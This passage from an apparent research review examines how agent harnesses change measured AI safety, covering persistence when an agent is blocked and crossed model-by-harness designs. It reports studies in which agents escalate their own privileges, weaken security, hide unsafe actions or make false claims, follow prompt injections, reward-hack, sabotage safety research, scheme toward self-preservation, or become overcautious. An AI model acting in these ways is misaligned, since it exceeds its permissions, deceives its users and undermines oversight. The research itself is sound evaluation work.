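Chen and colleagues also counted runs with unsafe requests, meaning attempts to get access the agent had not been given or changes that would weaken or bypass the existing tests. A request counted even if the environment refused it. With the help tool, the share of runs containing such a request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% (166 runs) to 0.68% (29 runs). Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for more than half of the 166 runs and for 24 of the 29.

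Models that persisted longer did not always behave less safely. Haiku reached the limit in 90% of runs but made an unsafe request in only 0.6%, while Sol never reached the limit but made unsafe requests in 4.1%. An evaluator who measured risk by run length would have wrongly rated Haiku as riskier than Sol.

Under the persistent barriers, every unsafe request came after the agent had collected sufficient evidence. This timing is partly to be expected, because an agent has little reason to seek extra access until something has blocked it, and most of the agent's calls came after it had sufficient evidence.

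Part of the drop in unsafe requests must come from the shorter runs, which gave agents fewer chances to make one. If the risk were proportional to the number of further calls, the fall from 38.9 calls to 17.5 would have lowered the rate to about 1.75%. The actual rate was lower, so the agents may also have become less inclined to make unsafe requests.

But unsafe requests may also be more common late in a run. In one of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs in the basic harness, they came at steps 69 and 74. In the paired run with the help tool, the agent handed the task over at step 43. If that is typical, ending runs early would remove disproportionately many unsafe requests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the two effects. Comparing only the first few steps after sufficient evidence, when most runs are still going, would partly separate them.

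### The risk of stopping too soon

Making it easier to stop can also make agents give up too soon. When the sandbox failed temporarily, ten runs with the help tool ended in a request for help, nine by Terra and one by Kimi. The sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls, and all ten runs left the bug unfixed. Terra's success rate on the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

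*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* describes a similar trade-off. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 tasks that require no code change. Five models in four harnesses made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the problem before fixing it helped, but they then left some partly fixed problems unfinished. An agent that always stops would get the best score on a persistence test that included no tasks that need more work.

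The help tool also worked only for some obstacles. Agents filed two tickets in 264 runs with a missing package, perhaps because they thought they could work around it. When the reported bug no longer existed, the share of runs that reached the limit didn't fall.

### Reminding the agent of what it has seen

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the harness could get Qwen3-Coder 30B to ask for help more often. They added a monitor that looks for certain patterns in the tool results, such as a refused edit, proof that another account owns the file and a failed attempt to change its permissions. When it finds one, the harness lists these observations for the model, prompts it to consider what work is still possible and offers a partly completed ticket. The model can still continue. The help tool was available with and without the monitor.

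The experiment used 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and five of the persistent barriers. Requests for help rose from 16.3% of runs to 42.5%. When the agent could not write to the source files, they rose from 4 runs to 79 out of 102. The monitor was designed not to send reminders when the sandbox was lost, because it could not distinguish a lasting failure from a temporary one. In that case, requests for help barely changed, from 62 runs to 59. This contrast is good evidence that the reminders and ready-made tickets caused the increase.

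When a request was accepted, a script also repaired the environment so the agent could continue. The share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Qwen's earlier failure to ask for help was therefore not a fixed trait, since the model asked far more often, with the same weights, when the harness collected evidence already in the context. The experiment shows little about running to the limit, because this happened only once without the monitor and never with it.

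### Repeating a call or trying something new

Two agents can make the same number of calls after being blocked and pose very different risks. In the merge example, an agent that requests the same merge fifty times wastes money, but one that tries fifty different things may find the emergency option. An evaluator should therefore count exact repeats separately from new attempts.

Chen and colleagues measured this persistence in the runs that lost the sandbox early. In the basic harness, Kimi and Haiku made similar numbers of further calls, averaging 70.6 and 74.0. But 79.3% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. Kimi therefore made about 15 different calls per run, and Haiku about 70.

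A call counts as new even if only a file name has changed, so a new call isn't always a new strategy. This fault also makes every command fail, so no new attempt could have succeeded. The paper doesn't give these counts for the other barriers, such as write-protected files, where a new attempt is more likely to break a rule.

The tickets suggest that the two models also persist in different situations. Haiku asked for help in all 102 runs with a lost sandbox, but in only 18 of the 102 runs where it could not write to the source files. Kimi asked for help in about half of the runs with a lost sandbox and in nearly all of those with protected files. Haiku may continue as long as its commands still work and there are other things to try, whereas Kimi may get stuck when every call returns the same error. If so, Haiku's persistence seems more likely to lead to a workaround, although Haiku made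 very few unsafe requests in this study.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two open models, Model E and Model F, which government AI institutes jointly tested as agents. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents attempted hacking puzzles and could call a tool to give up. Model E made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 28.9% of runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F. Model E also produced nearly identical consecutive passages of reasoning in 55.3% of runs, compared with 3.6% for Model F.

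Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E did so in fewer than 10%. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, and doubling the token limit barely improved its success rate. These puzzles were meant to be solvable, so Model E was right to keep trying for a while, but most of its extra effort achieved nothing.

In one of Model E's loops, the agent was trying to stop. On turn 71 it wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and it included what looks like a call to the give-up tool. The harness apparently did not register the call, so the run continued, and on turn 72 the agent wrote the same thing. An evaluator who counted only turns or repeats would have recorded this as persistence by the model.

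Sampling settings can also change the mix of repeats and new attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E made about 142% more distinct tool calls on the easier puzzles, while its average score fell by 39%. Model F changed less, perhaps because its other settings excluded unlikely words and Model E's did not. The gap between the two models in repeated calls may therefore partly reflect their settings, even though both ran at the same temperature with the same tools.

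## Testing several models in several harnesses

Unfinished-Bench ran 12 models with and without urging, and ImpasseBench ran eight models with and without a help tool. Both used a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks, but their harnesses were versions of one program. A wider crossed design uses harnesses that different teams wrote for different purposes, so an evaluator can check whether a finding about a model in one harness also holds in the others.

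### Reading a crossed table

Suppose an evaluator gives the merge task to two models, A and B. Each runs in a harness that stops at the first report and in one that re-prompts. The table shows invented rates at which the agents use the emergency option:

| | Stops at the first report | Re-prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Model B | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Average | 8.5% | 22% | 15.25% |

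The model effect is the difference between the row averages, so A breaks the rule 4.5 points more often than B. The harness effect is the difference between the column averages, so re-prompting adds 13.5 points. But re-prompting actually adds 25 points for A and only 2 for B, and the average is far from both. The extent to which a harness's effect differs from one model to another is called the interaction. Leaving out the environment, which is the same throughout, it is

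$$I = [p(A, h_2) - p(A, h_1)] - [p(B, h_2) - p(B, h_1)] = 25 - 2 = 23 \text{ points.}$$

The ranking also reverses, with A safer by 7 points in the harness that stops and B safer by 16 points in the one that re-prompts. An evaluator who published only the row averages would report that B is somewhat safer, which is wrong for the harness that stops. An equally large interaction can occur without a reversal. If B's rates were 2% and 4%, the interaction would still be 23 points, but B would be safer in both harnesses.

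Whether there is an interaction can also depend on how the evaluator measures change. If a harness raises one model's rate from 1% to 3% and another's from 10% to 30%, it adds 2 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other, but it triples both rates. The differences show an interaction and the ratios don't, so the evaluator should choose a measure before seeing the results. If the harness reverses the models' ranking, there is an interaction under either measure, because changing the scale doesn't change which rate is higher.

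In a two-by-two table, the margin of error on the interaction is twice that on the average harness effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average harness effect of the same size. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 95% interval for the 23-point interaction would extend from about 9 to 37 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal could be, because the interval for A's 7-point advantage in the first harness just includes zero. With 200 runs per cell, that interval would exclude zero.

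### Small averages that hide large effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models in four configurations on 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, which produced 62,808 responses. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 of them. Most of the rest were excluded because the wrong Gemini model answered 2,000 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gemini 3 Pro therefore has no results on that benchmark, and its overall average isn't comparable with the other models'.

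The simplest configuration was one direct call to the model. The others were a ReAct loop with three basic tools, a harness in which a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, and the map-reduce harness that splits each question into parts. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses counted as safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

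The study's plan set 2 points as the smallest difference that might affect a deployment decision. By that standard, ReAct and the critic were equivalent to a direct call on average, but map-reduce, with its 7.3-point fall, was not. The ReAct result is weak evidence about persistence, because that harness called the model again only after a tool call. Only about a quarter of its runs contained one, so most runs were a single reply.

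The critic's small average effect combines larger effects in opposite directions. The critic lowered the safety rate by 7.6 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, but raised it by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 2.1 points on sycophancy. The BBQ results suggest that the critic made the models too cautious rather than more prejudiced. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gives the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell.

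Averaging over models can hide just as much. Map-reduce lowered the overall safety rate by 15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2, but raised it by just under a point for Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models differed most on the sycophancy questions. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change in points |
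|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy differs by 35.6 points between Opus and Llama 4, and Opus falls from first place to third. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect.

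One possible explanation is that the harness sometimes passed the user's views along when it split up a question. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted agreeing in 18.7% of the cases with such a mention and 46.0% of those without. But the two groups contain different questions, so the mentions may not have caused the difference. The range of the five models' rates also shrank from 38 points to 16. That could happen if the harness garbled some questions and pushed every model closer to guessing.

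### How much of the fall came from lost answer options

As mentioned earlier, map-reduce dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. To see how much this mattered, the study restored the options for 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
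|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The columns total 854 safe answers with direct calls, 681 with map-reduce and 784 with the options restored, so restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss on these questions. That share is not a valid estimate for the overall fall of 7.3 points, because the 200 questions come from the two benchmarks where map-reduce lowered scores most. On a third benchmark, which tests whether models refuse the right requests, map-reduce raised the score. The modified harness also instructed the model in each call to consider the options, which may have helped too. The shares for individual models are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2.

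The October version also revises the study's comparison of question formats. On bias questions, the models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time with multiple choice and 99.2% with open answers. The gap was much larger in an earlier version, where the multiple-choice figure was 83%.

### Why a 0.5% share of the variance can still matter

*Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes 0.5% of the variance in outcomes to the type of harness and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The harness percentage is small largely because of how it is calculated, so it doesn't show that the harness hardly matters.

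Each response counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. If a fraction $p$ of all responses are safe, the total variance is $p(1-p)$. With the four configurations weighted equally, $p$ is about 0.7365, which gives a variance of 0.194. The harness's part is the average squared distance of the four configurations' rates from 73.65%:

$$\frac{2.25^2 + 1.45^2 + 1.35^2 + 5.05^2}{4} \approx 8.6 \text{ squared points} = 0.00086.$$

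Dividing 0.00086 by 0.194 gives about 0.4%. The paper reports 0.5% because its method also accounts for missing responses. Most of the variance comes from differences between individual responses, which no average rate can remove, and a fall of 7.3 points is small by comparison.

The invented merge results show the same thing. The harness accounts for 3.5% of the variance between runs, the model for 0.4% and their interaction for 2.6%. The remaining 93.5% is variation among runs of the same model in the same harness. Yet switching to the harness with re-prompts makes model A break the rule six times as often.

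The harness's share of the variance also reflects only its average effect. Changes that go in opposite directions for different models or benchmarks cancel out in that average and are counted as interactions instead. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction of harness and benchmark accounts for 1.5% of the variance, three times as much as the harness alone, and the interaction of model and harness accounts for another 0.5%. The model-harness figure excludes most of the contrast between Opus and Llama 4, because that contrast occurs on one benchmark and largely disappears when the four benchmarks are combined.

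The shares also depend on what the researcher chose to test. Without map-reduce, the harness's share would have been close to zero. The benchmark's share is large mainly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. With direct calls, 90.8% of answers on BBQ were safe, compared with 33.8% on sycophancy. A company that has already chosen its model and task needs to know how much the harness changes the results for that combination, rather than how the benchmarks compare. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, for example, the safety rate varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

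### When the safest model depends on the harness

The full results for the four models that Bai and colleagues ran in all three harnesses show how much a ranking can change. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim, so lower is safer:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes Agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
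| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

MiniMax M3 is the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, but GLM-5.2 is the safest in Nanobot. No harness is the safest for every model. Nanobot has the lowest average attack rate, but moving from Nanobot to Hermes Agent lowers MiniMax's rate by 12 points and raises DeepSeek's by 28. The 40-point difference between these two effects is the interaction between model and harness, and it is far larger than the few points by which these attack rates varied between repetitions.

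About 66% of the variation in these rates among the 12 cells is due to the model, 18.5% to the harness and 15.5% to the interaction between them. The harness's share would be only about 3% if it were measured against the variation among individual runs, as in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, even though GLM-5.2's rate is more than four times as high in one harness as in another. Reports that give a variance share should therefore state which variation it is measured against.

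Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only in OpenClaw. Opus 4.7's rate there was 47.7%, which was 7 points better than GLM-5.2's in the same harness. Opus looks 17 points worse when compared with GLM-5.2's average of 30.4%, because that average includes lower rates from two harnesses that Opus never ran in.

Tables of published agent scores usually have many gaps like these, because developers submit whichever combinations they like. *How good is your harness?* introduces a statistical method that attributes the variation in agents' scores to their models and harnesses. The simplest calculation of this kind treats each score as a sum,

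$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \varepsilon_{mh},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what model $m$ adds, $\beta_h$ is what harness $h$ adds, and $\varepsilon_{mh}$ is whatever is left over. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the known scores then separate the two contributions. This works even if some combinations are missing, provided that shared models and harnesses link the rest.

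On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the paper found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. The simple sum doesn't account for this interaction. For example, the average rate for Bai and colleagues' four models was 22 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, so the sum would predict a rate of about 25% for Opus 4.7 in Nanobot. But the individual drops ranged from 4 points for MiniMax to 42 for GLM-5.2, and a drop within that range would put Opus anywhere from 6% to 43%. An evaluator who needs the rate for a particular combination has to test that combination.

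### Harmful requests to science agents

Harness effects can also vary between models from the same developer. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models. They tested each model without an agent harness and in five harnesses designed for scientific work. A request counted as a failure if a panel of judges, all using GPT-5.5, found that at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

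The researchers first sent the requests directly, without disguising their purpose. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of them. It failed on 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The table shows the change from the model without a harness, in percentage points:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
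| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each request is worth 2 points, so the smallest changes could easily be chance. DrugAgent's effect ranges from 70 points with GPT-5.2, which is far too large to be chance, to zero with GPT-6-Luna. Testing only one of these two models would make DrugAgent seem either dangerous with any model or harmless, depending on which was tested.

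GPT-6-Luna's consistent refusal of direct requests for harmful chemistry did not extend to an adaptive attack, under which its failure rate was 2% without a harness and between 8% and 30% in the five harnesses. Its apparent stability depended on the kind of request as well as on the model. For GPT-5.2, the same attack succeeded on 56% of requests without a harness, and the harnesses changed that rate by between −20 and +20 points. A claim that holds across harnesses may therefore still hold for only one kind of environment.

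Lee, Sriram and Erichson say they don't know which parts of the harnesses cause the changes. Better chemistry skills might contribute, since ChemToolAgent and Biomni also raised GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 68% and 70%, respectively. A model that answers more competently will produce more answers that count as harmful, even if it refuses just as often. But the researchers also tested every model on the same requests without a harness, so they can attribute each change to the harness and not to the model's weights.

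### Ordinary errors in four harnesses

Each of these studies involves an attacker or a user with harmful aims. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, come closer to the merge example, where the agent has a legitimate task and meets an obstacle. They asked agents to do simple jobs, such as summarising a file or reading a web page, and then simulated an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a refused permission or a "page not found" message.

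Of the 1,920 runs with an error, 1,244 (64.8%) included unsafe behaviour of at least medium severity, such as getting around access controls or searching well beyond the task. In more than half of these 1,244 runs, the agent didn't report the behaviour to the user. The researchers also compared the runs with matching runs without the error and found that exploration in response to errors was associated with unsafe behaviour. Evaluators worry about this link between persistence and rule-breaking. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not make the unsafe behaviour less frequent.

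The study tested only 16 of the 32 possible combinations of eight models and four harnesses. GPT-5 was the only model in all four harnesses. The other OpenAI models ran in Codex and Magentic-One, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 ran only in Magentic-One. Comparing Gemini's overall rate with GPT-5's would therefore confound the effect of the model with that of the harness.

The 64.8% is also an average over an uneven mixture of runs, and a different mixture could have given a different rate. The published run counts imply that GPT-5 supplied 912 of the 1,920 runs, and that 840 involved a missing web page. Regardless of the mixture, unsafe behaviour occurred with every combination tested, so it can't be a fault of one harness or one model.

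GPT-5's results do allow a comparison of all four harnesses with the model held fixed. The table gives some of the counts:

| Obstacle and behaviour | Runs per harness | Claw Code | Codex | HAL Generalist Agent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission refused: raised its own privileges | 18 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Protected file: raised its own privileges | 18 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| Missing web page: searched the web beyond the task | 120 | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
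| Missing web page: weakened the security of its connections | 120 | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Missing web page: made false or unsupported claims | 120 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |

The harnesses differ in both the kind and the amount of unsafe behaviour that appears. When a web page was missing, GPT-5 searched far beyond the task in 83 of 120 runs in HAL and in none in Claw Code. But it weakened the security of its connections much more often in Claw Code, and it made false or unsupported claims in two thirds of its runs in Codex. Almost any of the four harnesses could look safest if an evaluator counted only one of these behaviours.

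The results also depend on what blocks the task. In Claw Code, GPT-5 raised its own privileges in 1 of 18 runs when the system refused permission to read an ordinary file, but in 10 of 18 when the user asked for a protected one. In the merge example, an evaluator who tested only one way of blocking the task could badly misjudge the harness's effect.

It is hard to say which parts of the harnesses produce these patterns, because Jha and colleagues mostly used default settings, so the prompts, tools and stopping rules all differ at once. They also gave Codex and Claw Code full access to files and commands, reasoning that many people run them that way. When an agent was denied permission, it could still become an administrator without a password. Some people would consider it reasonable for an agent to do this to read a file the user had asked for. The classification is at least consistent,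 since human experts agreed with the labelling model on 96.5% of the behaviours they checked and on 89.2% of the severity ratings.

### What would support a claim about the model

An evaluator can claim that one model is more likely to break rules than another only if the first model does worse in every harness, by more than chance would explain. In Bai and colleagues' table, Kimi K2.6 does worse than MiniMax M3 by at least 28 points in each harness, which meets this condition. GLM-5.2 does not meet it, even though its average is 6 points worse than MiniMax's.

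Three harnesses are still a small sample for a claim about untested harnesses. If the order of two models were random in each harness, all three would produce the same order a quarter of the time, and six would do so one time in 32. The evidence is stronger than this count suggests when margins are large, as Kimi's are, and weaker when harnesses share code or prompts, because the tests then partly repeat each other.

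The harnesses also have to differ in whatever might explain the behaviour. To study persistence, some should include completion instructions and re-prompts and others should not, and they should offer the agent different ways to stop. If one model breaks more rules than another in five harnesses that all urge the agent to finish, the result supports a claim about how the two models respond to urging, but not about which would break more rules without it.

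The tasks need to vary for the same reason, as GPT-6-Luna's results show. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated how reliably average scores would distinguish its models with other harnesses and benchmarks of the same kind. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88. Most of the uncertainty comes from having complete results for only five models, so the low estimate doesn't prove that models lack stable differences. But four harnesses and four benchmarks were not enough to establish such differences, and the paper estimates that eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks would raise the figure only to about 0.5.

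To show that a model tends to break rules, without comparing it to another model, an evaluation must find a substantial rate of rule-breaking in every harness. The lowest rate is therefore more informative than the highest or the average. An average over harnesses also gives each one equal weight, whereas a judgement about deployment should weight them by use. In the invented example, A has the highest rate, 30%, but the evidence of a tendency is stronger for B. B breaks the rule in 12% to 14% of runs whether or not the harness re-prompts it, while A breaks it in only 5% of runs without re-prompts.

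The interaction can also support a claim about A, as long as the claim includes the condition. A seems to respond much more strongly to re-prompts than B does, and since both models ran in the same two harnesses, the difference must come from the models. To show that re-prompts are responsible, rather than another difference between the harnesses, the evaluator would have to switch them on and off within each harness. If turning them on raised A's rate sharply in both harnesses but barely changed B's, the claim "A breaks this rule when software keeps sending it back to work" would be well supported.

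## Testing claims about propensities and model organisms

An evaluator can use a crossed design to show that model A responds more strongly to re-prompts than model B, but not to show why. The two models may differ in developer, size and training data, and any of these could explain the difference. To support the claim that a particular training run made a model stubborn, the evaluator needs a control model that started from the same weights but did not receive that training.

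### Choosing the control

The simplest control is the model before the training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compare organisms with this base model and argue that a high rate of the intended behaviour is not enough, because narrow training can damage other abilities. In one published set of organisms, two models each showed the planted quirk in 71% of cases, but one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. That model would be a poor organism for studying persistence, because it might repeat a failed call as a result of the damage, and anyone counting calls would mistake this for persistence.

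Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model, so a stricter control receives similar training without the trait. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this with five organisms built from the small open model Qwen3-8B. Each control was trained on the same user prompts as its organism, but with good answers. One trait, task laziness, is almost the opposite of persistence, since the model stops after completing 25% to 60% of a list of tasks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses similar pairs of organisms and controls, and points out that they work only if the control shows little of the trait.

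For the merge task, researchers could train one copy of a model on transcripts in which the agent keeps going after the refusal, and another on transcripts in which it reports the block. But the second copy has learned to stop, so the gap between the two would exaggerate the effect of the stubbornness training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) shows how large this exaggeration can be. Under restricted permissions, with 48 attempts per model, the base model completed its task safely in 72.9% of attempts, compared with 25.0% for a copy trained on task rewards and 91.7% for a copy trained with a penalty for violations. The two trained copies are 66.7 points apart, but the task training accounts for only 47.9. That 47.9-point drop is not the increase in violations, because an attempt can fail to be a safe completion without breaking a rule. A study of trained persistence should include the base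 model as well as the matched control.

### Organisms made by training and by a prompt

A developer can also make a stubborn agent in a minute by adding "never accept that a task is blocked" to the system prompt. Some researchers would call the result a model organism, although Wang and colleagues reserve the term for fine-tuned models. The prompt is part of the harness, and the model's weights are unchanged. If the agent then misuses the emergency option, the evaluator has learned how the model responds to that sentence, but very little about what it would do without it.

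Prompted organisms are still an easy way to check whether a monitor detects a stubborn agent or whether a step budget restrains one. They can't support a claim that training produced a trait, because no training took place.

The distinction is less clear when a trained trait needs a prompt to bring it out. The five Qwen organisms misbehave only under a system prompt that suggests little oversight. The evaluator can test whether the weights matter by giving the control the same prompt. If the control behaves well and the organism doesn't, the difference comes from the training.

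### A difference in differences

Suppose researchers train an organism to be stubborn and run it on the merge task alongside a matched control, with and without re-prompts. The table shows invented rates of misusing the emergency option:

| | Without re-prompts | With re-prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Organism | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 30 points | 15 points |

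Training raised the starting rate by 15 points. It also raised the response to the harness, since re-prompts add 25 points for the organism and 10 for the control. The second effect is a difference in differences,

$$D = (50 - 25) - (20 - 10) = 15 \text{ points},$$

which is the interaction from the crossed design, with the organism and its control as the two models. The organism's 50% can then be split into four parts: 10 points that the control shows anyway, 15 from training alone, 10 from re-prompts alone and 15 from the two together. An evaluator who had only the 50% figure might have credited all of it to the training.

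The 15 points from the combination appear only when the effect is measured in percentage points. Re-prompts doubled both models' rates, so measured as a ratio, training didn't change the response to the harness. A gap in percentage points could also arise if a re-prompt just gives each model a second, independent chance to break the rule. The control's rate would then go from 10% to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ and the organism's from 25% to $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\%$, a difference in differences of about 10 points, even if the organism were no more sensitive than the control to the words of the re-prompt. A third condition like the marker-only runs of Lee and colleagues, which gave agents another turn but no instruction to continue, would help separate the effect of the extra chance from the effect of the wording.

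Like any interaction, $D$ takes many runs to detect. With 100 per cell, its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31 points.

That interval applies to one organism. Another training run with the same recipe could produce a more or less stubborn model, so a claim about the recipe requires several organisms.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models stubborn

One might expect reinforcement learning to make agents more persistent in general, because it mostly rewards the actions that usually work. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a puzzle world where they could calculate the right amount of persistence. An agent has to open a locked chest, and a key normally works 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. If a fraction $v$ of locks have changed, the probability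 that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1 - v)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $v = 0.05$, one failure raises the probability from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability exceeds about 44%, so the ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who followed this formula, then used reinforcement learning to reward success. Before reinforcement learning, a model assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two; afterwards, it assigned 10% and 77%. The models had become more persistent in situations where that helped them succeed, and less persistent in others.

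The result was different when the original games rarely showed the switch. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, so the outcome depended on how often the models encountered successful switches.

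In the intermediate cases, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Of the models from 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Researchers who had trained one model could have concluded either that the recipe makes models resist switching or that it removes that resistance.

These are tiny models in a world with no rules to break, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not vary a harness. But the study suggests one way training could produce agents that keep going when blocked. If a model almost never reports a block during training, or its training harness never rewards a report, reinforcement learning has little opportunity to teach it to stop.

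### The organism that learned to reward hack

A trained trait can also be visible in one setting and hidden in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flawed tests during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that later safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained on some agentic tests. An evaluator who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the misalignment was gone. But the chat and agentic tests differ in tasks as well as harnesses, so the result doesn't show that the harness alone elicited the misalignment.

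Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments come closer to isolating one part of the harness, the system prompt. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it general questions. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. The format alone can't explain this, because the rate under that prompt rose with the share of insecure code in training. Persistence could depend on the harness's messages in the same way. A model organism that learned to be stubborn from transcripts full of re-prompts might seem ordinary until a harness sends it a similar message.

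Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the reward-hacking result with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and a well-chosen control. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and loopholes that let it pass anyway, and the controls in the same environment with the loopholes closed. Across five training runs per condition, only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned.

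A third group trained with the loopholes open and a prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to hack, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The prompt was absent from those tests, so its effect must have been in the weights. Harness text can therefore affect both what a model learns in training and how it behaves in a test. Researchers who train a persistent model organism should record the training harness as carefully as the test harness.

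Asking a model organism about its trait is not a reliable test either. Jose and Stastny also trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then described reward hacking favourably, as intended, but after learning to hack they were more misaligned than models that learned to hack without training on the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

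Some trained traits survive a change of harness. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in coding environments with tools, then ran ImpossibleBench's programming puzzles both with and without tools. Models first trained in rule-following learned to cheat in both versions. The effect varied by task, however. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b's cheating rose sharply on the puzzles but only slightly on the benchmark's SWE-bench tasks.

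### Voluntary and guided scheming

Evaluators studying a ready-made model's propensity have no model organism to compare with a control, but they can vary how strongly the setup encourages the behaviour. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned one. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a harmless task that it should be able to complete honestly, such as a security audit at a bank. The prompt can add any of four things: a long-term goal such as ensuring its own continued deployment, pressure such as a threat to end its contract, a hint about how to pursue the goal, and a notice about monitoring. Setups without hints test whether agents scheme voluntarily, and those with hints test whether they can scheme when guided.

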